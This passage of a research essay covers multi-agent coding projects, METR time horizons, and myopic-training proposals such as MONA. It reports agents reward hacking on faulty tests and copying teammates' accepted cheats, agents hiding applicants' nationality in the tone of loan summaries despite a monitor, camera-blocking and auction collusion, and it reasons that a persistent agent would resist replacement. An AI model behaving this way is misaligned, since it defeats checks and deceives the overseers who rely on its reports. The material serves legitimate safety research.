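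Cursor also initially required every change to leave the entire program working. A single typing error could hold everyone up, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in one another's way. When the engineers relaxed the rule, the error rate stayed small and roughly constant, for the same reason as with a push on the temperature difference inside a room. If workers introduce 60 errors an hour and each is fixed after 20 minutes, there are about 20 errors at any time, however long the project runs. Lin suggests that an agent should regularly take a snapshot of the program and fix the remaining errors before release.

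A balance like this depends on workers running into errors and fixing them, but they don't do this when the design itself is unsuitable. An early version of the browser settled on an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions, which the engineers revised as they learned. People noticed this slow-developing problem between runs, and in a later run the agents fixed it by restructuring the browser into many self-contained parts. The program was badly broken at first but worked again within a few days. Agents then spent much less time waiting for code to compile and got through several times as much work.

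### Larger teams later in 2026

OpenAI built an advertising product for ChatGPT in six weeks. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang, who said that Codex agents had written all the code. The engineers acted as managers. They used several layers of tests, kept agents in isolated environments, and reviewed proposed changes in batches. Yang said the problems included poor-quality code, or "slop", and unsafe actions by agents, and he advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

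Zehentleitner (2026), in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, used a similar arrangement on a smaller project, building an application in 78 hours with seven agents in separate sessions. Five agents each had one part of the system, such as search or user accounts. The sixth maintained the shared code library, and the seventh coordinated the rest. These last two therefore worked mainly on the links between modules. Zehentleitner spent 20 to 24 hours on the project himself, more than a quarter of the total time.

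*Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports on a talk by Clement Pang, who built a tool for running large teams of agents. Pang replaces long-running agents before their memory fills up. A fresh agent receives the old one's information and takes over. The team's specification is stored outside any agent's memory, where all of them can read and edit it. Pang also finds that reviewers who never saw the original discussion regularly suggest an option that the first agent missed. These are one builder's impressions, but they agree with Cursor's experience that a newcomer can be useful because it has less information.

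The main fixes from these projects fall into the following types.

| Problem | Fix | Type |
|---|---|---|
| New features break old ones | Tests that run on every change | Persistent record |
| A new session doesn't know the current state | Progress files, shared specification | Persistent record |
| Agents write the same function twice | An agent that merges duplicates | Periodic reviewer |
| Small errors remain in the shared code | A clean-up before each release | Periodic reviewer |
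| A round of work ends too early or goes off course | A judge, followed by a fresh start | Periodic reviewer |
| Agents avoid hard changes that affect many parts | A planner responsible for the whole | Persistent agent |
| A long-running agent drifts | A replacement that receives its knowledge | Persistent record |

Only the planner clearly counts as a persistent agent, and the compiler team managed without a planner. But that team had excellent test suites and a correct compiler to compare its own with, which each agent could use to decide what to do next. A project without such a reference may need a planner more. None of the projects included a controlled comparison of the same work with and without a planner.

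### How much one agent can do alone

The non-profit METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert would take, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less time. Opus 4.6, which wrote the compiler, had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

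Writing the compiler would have taken a person far longer than that, but METR doesn't count every big project as a long task. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who knows what has already been tried. By this definition, much of the work on the compiler consisted of short tasks, but compiling the kernel was a long task until Carlini used GCC to divide it.

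How long a task today's models can complete depends heavily on the kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses a general index of capability to estimate that the best model of September 2026 would have a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks, at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the figure measured on real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure from Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares estimates and measurements for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

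Part of the difference comes from the tasks. METR's are self-contained and have results a computer can check, while a company's work is messier. Critics of Naam's comparison also point out that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

The in-house results look much better if we accept a lower success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks people give them that would take a person two to four hours. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that its system could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Current models can therefore sometimes do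 several days' work alone, but not yet dependably across ordinary research.

The exact horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the differences between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change how fast they double. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

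METR's update found that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Choosing which slow variable a project should monitor is probably more like designing those tests than like writing a function.

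### Teams compared with a single agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when dividing work between agents helps. They ran models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team, for 260 combinations in total. Each team had the same tools and the same total step limit as a single agent, so each team member had fewer steps.

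In one kind of team, the members worked separately and a program joined their answers. In another, the members discussed the answer, and in a third, a coordinator divided the work and checked it. The fourth had both a coordinator and discussion among members. The table gives average success rates for the first three on four of the task sets.

| Task | Single agent | Separate members | Discussion | Coordinator |
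|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study a company's regulation while others study other aspects of it. Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step changes what is available for the next. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did any necessary work, and the team used up its steps on messages.

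The order of the steps may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse when a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and both the Minecraft and office tasks are above that level. But teams lost little on the office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was higher, so the structure of the Minecraft tasks probably matters too.

On real software bugs, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 2% to 15% in relative terms. This is weak evidence, because each combination faced only 20 bugs. It also doesn't contradict the compiler project, because Kim and colleagues held the total budget fixed, whereas Carlini's 16 agents worked at the same time and could spend far more in two weeks than one agent could.

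One study reports that teams whose members worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. A coordinator that checks results does seem to help, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

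A single agent can also take on the roles of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written skills can come close to a team's results while using far fewer tokens. The agent gets worse at choosing skills once the library passes a certain size, mainly because too many of the skills are similar. None of these experiments lasted long enough for slow effects to build up between agents.

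### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that learn from one another's work can also copy bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on *reward hacking*, or cheating to pass an automatic check. Each programming problem came with a faulty test that every correct program failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the wrong answer it expects. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time.

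Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. The other 191 were copies of Luna. Among the Luna copies, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The growth reinforced itself, as with the crossed thermostats, because six neighbours could copy each new cheater. But on the other problem in this experiment, all 3,055 submissions followed the rules, so how far a cheat spreads evidently depends on the problem.

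The figures of 44% and 2% don't prove copying by themselves, since a problem that invites cheating would make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid changed only the record of teammates' work. When the record included one cheat that the system had accepted, rather than none, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Luna's starting rate of 44% is much higher than the rate for agents working alone, because the agents in these experiments also read that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests.

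Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection because the cheat stayed in the record as a working example for other agents to copy. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, the number of cheaters fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. A similar note inside the record made almost no difference. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning in the chat. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before anything is accepted. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

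The choice of model matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that Opus 4.7, an earlier Claude model, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. A team made up of copies of one model risks having the same weakness in every member, as does the firm whose temps all come from one agency.

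Vaid also tested whether the habit lasts by giving agents that had seen an accepted cheat a new problem with an empty record. Of those that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. A fresh start therefore removed most of the habit that the longer memory had preserved. It might not help if the fresh agent could still see the accepted cheat, because a single example was enough to influence Luna.

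## Proposals to keep AI short-horizon and leave the long view to an overseer

In Cursor's browser project, the top planner was responsible for the whole goal, while each worker saw one task. Simon reported in 1962 that executives were believed to plan further ahead the higher they rank, which would make firms similar. He offered no data for this but compared it with physics, where a molecule's vibrations are slower than those of the electrons in its atoms, which are slower than processes inside the nuclei.

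Slow motion at the top doesn't by itself require a planner, though, since molecules have it and no part of a molecule plans anything. Simon also used "hierarchy" for any system of parts within parts, even if no part controls another. In a firm or a software project, the long view could come from a person, an AI system, or a fixed rule such as the shared computer's limit of three programs. But a rule covers only the slow variables its author knew about, and many safety researchers hope to avoid AI systems with long-term goals. The best-known proposals therefore put people at the top and have AI do bounded work below them.

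### Short-term AI under human leaders

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued for this arrangement in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They call a goal long-term if it requires planning over large scales of time, complexity and numbers of people, as a company's ten-year strategy does. Designing a bridge counts as short-term, although the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. The distinction depends on how soon somebody can judge the work. An AI system with short-term goals in this sense has a myopic objective, regardless of how much it remembers.

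They argue that AI could take control from people only if some powerful systems had long-term goals and could beat people assisted by short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI.

They doubt that the all-AI firm would have much advantage, mainly because distant events are hard for anyone to predict. Complex weather models beat simple rules of thumb for some days but then do no better, and they expect the same in business and politics. They also cite Swedish army tests of cognitive ability, in which the chief executives of large companies averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, even though the executives earned three times as much. If processing information were the key to long-range decisions, they argue, companies would hire chief executives from the very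 top of the scale.

The Swedish figures cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it. The argument from weather applies to chaotic systems, and many slow variables are not chaotic. For example, two thermometers and the leak rate were enough to forecast the insulated building for two weeks. But such regularity supports Barak and Edelman's conclusion in another way, because where a slow variable moves regularly, a simple aggregate model does nearly as well as the best possible planner, as it did in the power station with two generating units. A person who follows the right two numbers is then at little disadvantage against a superhuman strategist, though it is hard to know which numbers to follow.

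In the arrangement they prefer, an AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling at a loss, and justifies it by a measure people can check, such as market share. An AI chief executive would instead follow a strategy too intricate to explain, like a chess program that gives up its queen because it has an answer to every reply. The company's directors would have to trust it for years before seeing whether the strategy worked.

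Barak and Edelman also doubt that short-term training would regularly produce long-term goals. A language model that maximized its total score over a long text could write "blah" about ten times. It would score poorly on those words but almost perfectly afterward, because another "blah" would be easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately on text that people had written. They concede that a system might still acquire long-term goals for subtle reasons, but think preventing this would be easier than aligning a system whose designers gave it such goals.

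One reader of the essay objected that engineers need long-term plans too, since a good software engineer chooses a program's structure with later work in mind. SlopCodeBench supports the objection, because its tests did not check for the tangled functions that later agents would have to work with.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had developed a related proposal in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which completes a bounded task with limited time and resources. Planning can be one of these services, because a system can draft a long-term plan without any stake in whether anybody adopts it. In his 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model*, some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and other systems carry it out under a schedule and a budget. Drexler therefore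 expects AI to be more useful for long-range planning than Barak and Edelman do, but he too leaves the long-term goals to people.

### Competition and missing information

Both proposals face the pressure Carlsmith described, since a firm that lets AI run the whole task doesn't have to wait for a person. If a manager needs five minutes to judge each AI proposal, they can judge at most 96 in an eight-hour day. Simon noted that a person can hold only one conversation at a time, so adding AI workers doesn't raise this limit. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output doubled.

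Barak and Edelman answer that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, and that people will have short-term AI to help them check. They also think training favours short tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps and earns a reward. Models have learned to complete much longer tasks since 2022, so this obstacle now looks weaker. A better reply may be that the overseer can judge a rule once instead of every action, as the workshop's manager did by setting a charge. Routine work then doesn't have to wait for a person, though somebody has to notice when the rule goes out of date.

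A different difficulty with splitting a long job among short-horizon workers is that people keep getting better at handling an unusual system over weeks or months of working with it. A commenter made this point in the discussion of *A Bear Case*, a 2025 forecast in which Thane Ruthenis doubted that any known method would lead to AI with general human abilities. In the commenter's example, an employer could replace Alice with Bob at any moment during a long task. If Bob could carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice and a look at her notes, workers can do the task in relay. The commenter expected future models to manage such tasks but doubted that this would be enough to transform the world. Another participant thought relay tasks might be enough to speed up AI research significantly.

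Ruthenis replied that even if a task suits a relay, the workers may not know it. Someone who could see the whole project might find a simple chain of steps, with little to pass on at each one. But Alice, working in the middle of the chain, has to decide what to write down before she knows what the later stages will need.

Storage is cheap, so Alice can give Bob everything instead of choosing what to pass on, which solves part of this problem. In Liu's experiment, the two strongest models recovered most of what the chain had lost once they could read the full record. Bob then has to know what to search for, but he can judge that better than Alice because he knows what his own stage requires. Another commenter argued that large organisations work because some of their members ignore the official division of labour when it gets in the way. To do that sensibly, a worker needs some understanding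 of the larger goal, which a strictly bounded task doesn't provide.

In the comments under *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis also predicted that more training would lengthen models' working horizons only slightly, and at steeply growing cost. Models working in short sessions have since produced a C compiler, so software work passed from one session to the next can go further than he expected, at least with tests as good as that project's.

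### MONA: approval in place of foresight

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, builds the division between worker and overseer into training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a system so that it earns as much reward as possible over a whole episode. In state s, training favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards expected at later steps. An early action can therefore earn credit for a reward that arrives much later, even if the agent gets that reward by deceiving whoever gives it. Farquhar and colleagues drop the later rewards and add a judgement about the future, so that training maximises

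rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another AI model. During training, the overseer can take far longer over each judgement than would be practical in use. In most of their experiments, the researchers cut each recorded episode into single steps before training on it, so later rewards could not be credited to earlier actions.

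The agent may still know how to prepare a trick for the next step, but training never rewards it for doing so. It does have an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making a poor plan sound good. MONA therefore addresses only *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps to work. Developers need other methods to prevent cheating within a single action.

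Approval works like the charge in the workshop, with rᴵ = 1 and rᴬ = −2 for a hard step. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if approval equals the expected value of the next state under the best possible policy, one-step optimisation produces a best possible policy.

The overseer doesn't have to be very good. If its approval reflects how things would go if the overseer finished the job, the agent does at least as well as the overseer would alone. Similarly, in the workshop, even a charge calculated for a shop that always runs hard was enough to make gentle running the better choice.

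### Four experiments

Farquhar and colleagues gave both training methods the same supervision in each comparison. In the first environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash receives a short programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code that has to pass those tests. A fixed copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but nothing checks whether the tests cover the problem.

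Barak and Edelman had used a similar example. They saw no reason to worry that a system would write a bad test to get more reward later, because its training would reward each task separately. The experiment supports them, but only when that condition holds. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits both steps together, the agent learned to write the same test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. MONA got less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the scores don't show how well either method would do with a model that tried its best from the start.

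In the second environment, the same kind of model summarises a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances indicate the right answer 70% of the time and nationality always does. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. MONA averaged about 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, although a monitor detected almost no mention of nationality in either agent's summaries.

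The agent had hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent called her debt-to-income ratio very low when the application described her as Welsh, but warned of an extremely low margin when the application described her as English.

The agent doesn't seem to have learned this to escape the monitor, since it kept hiding nationality after the researchers accidentally rewarded open mentions of it. *MONA three month later*, a 2025 update, reports hidden encoding even without any pressure from monitoring. The researchers suspect the model's ordinary safety training causes it.

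The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can collect the reward twice by first blocking the camera with a box. A neural network learned to do this under ordinary reinforcement learning, but learned to push in only one box under MONA. Training with MONA also corrected a network that always cheated at the start.

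A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid in a series of auctions and could have gained by taking turns winning at low prices. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tried several ways of colluding, such as signalling their limits through opening bids of 0.0001 or 0.01, but then settled into competitive bidding, as the MONA agents did.

### What MONA costs

We can learn little from these results about how much useful performance MONA gives up, because the researchers designed the three main environments so that the extra reward came from cheating. Farquhar and colleagues expect a real loss elsewhere. Top players first took the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol for a blunder, and later judged it brilliant. No human overseer would have approved the move in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it.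 The researchers advised against using MONA on the AI systems of 2025, because people could still mostly detect and correct cheating by those systems.

In the grid, random errors in the approval also made the one-step agent less reliable. Letting it look several steps ahead restored good performance, but with too long a horizon it began to block the camera. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, agents could look further ahead before they cheated. A developer who doesn't know the length of the shortest harmful plan can't rely on this margin.

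A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that counts only the next step's reward earns 91 in total, while one that counts the next two steps' rewards ends at −91, because the route that looks better over two steps ends badly.

The approval in the grid came from a program that already had the best policy, and real overseers have no such program. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with two simple models trained on examples. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two.

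| Training in the grid | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so only the last row is new. Heath trained that agent for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. The agent seldom finished the task, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Heath acknowledges that longer training might make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

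### Effects the overseer can't foresee

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve approval in the loan experiment by basing it on what an action led to. They had an unchanging copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the score of that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent began to hide nationality in its summaries again. It no longer had to coordinate with its own later step, because a gloomy summary swayed the unchanging model too.

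They conclude that approval should depend only on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. Using a prediction market to set the approval could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high score without explaining why.

This rule makes slow effects harder to handle, because people often discover them from their consequences. The workshop's manager calculated the charge from a log of breakdowns. A manager who had never seen a breakdown might have set it at zero, and MONA would then have trained every worker to run hard. Ordinary reinforcement learning over a long enough episode could have discouraged hard running, because the losses would have reduced its reward whether or not anybody understood why. MONA removes an agent's reason to seek harmful long-term plans, but it also removes this way of learning about long-term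 harm that nobody planned.

Farquhar and colleagues think a myopic agent is highly unlikely to find a long-term cheat by accident. This is plausible because cheating takes an unusual combination of steps. Wear on a shaft, duplicated code and stray files are much easier to cause, because they result from doing whatever is most convenient at the time. The researchers also advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Small steps make cheating easier to spot, but a single stray file looks harmless even under careful inspection.

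The manager can still use the log without undoing MONA's protection if he learns from it how shafts break and uses that knowledge to judge new actions. He must not approve actions just because good figures followed them. An overseer who did that in the grid would soon approve of blocking the camera, since episodes where the camera is blocked end with two rewards instead of one.

### Whether tracking a slow variable takes a long-term goal

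If the system that tracks slow variables only has to measure and report, developers can keep it as short-sighted as the workers. Measurement and a simple response were enough in several of the earlier cases, including the power grid's slow controller and the automatic reports on complex functions. An AI system could do harder versions of this work with a myopic objective, such as accurately listing today's duplicated functions. Calculations that span years don't need a long-term goal either, as Drexler's planning services show.

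However, somebody had already chosen what these systems should measure. An AI system whose only goal is to count duplicates accurately has no reason to mention that two departments have begun copying each other into every email. A persistent agent with the goal of making the project succeed would look for such changes without being asked, even after a hundred days of finding none. It would also have a reason to resist replacement, since that could stop it from finishing the project.

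People could do some of this searching through short tasks. A fresh reviewer could spend a day looking for slow problems that aren't on the list, and earn approval according to the evidence it finds. It would have some motive to exaggerate, and the overseer might dismiss a true warning that was hard to follow, but the reviewer would gain nothing by protecting its own future. None of the experiments described here compares such reviewers with a persistent agent. The models' failure to design useful new tests for METR is a bad sign for both, since either would have to work out for itself what to measure.

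Measuring the slow state also gives influence to whoever summarises it. An executive who can hold only one conversation at a time depends on summaries, as did the unchanging model that decided on loans. The agent learned to sway that model through tone, without needing to misstate an applicant's income or expenses. An aggregate model leaves even more room for this kind of influence because it omits detail by design. Accurate averages over the wrong groups can hide a slow variable completely.

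A myopic objective weakens a system's incentive to steer decisions but leaves other incentives in place. A system whose reward depends on the eventual decision has an incentive to influence it. If its reward depends only on approval of the summary, it no longer has that incentive, but it may still learn to write what its reader likes, such as good news about the reader's own plan.

Farquhar and colleagues exposed the loan agent by changing only an applicant's nationality and checking whether its decisions got worse. An overseer could test reports on slow variables in the same way, for example by adding a known drift to the data or changing the name of the person who proposed a plan. The overseer could also read some of the raw measurements or get a second summary from a different model. But changing an input reveals only an influence that somebody thinks to test, and the researchers knew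 to test nationality because they had built the data around it.
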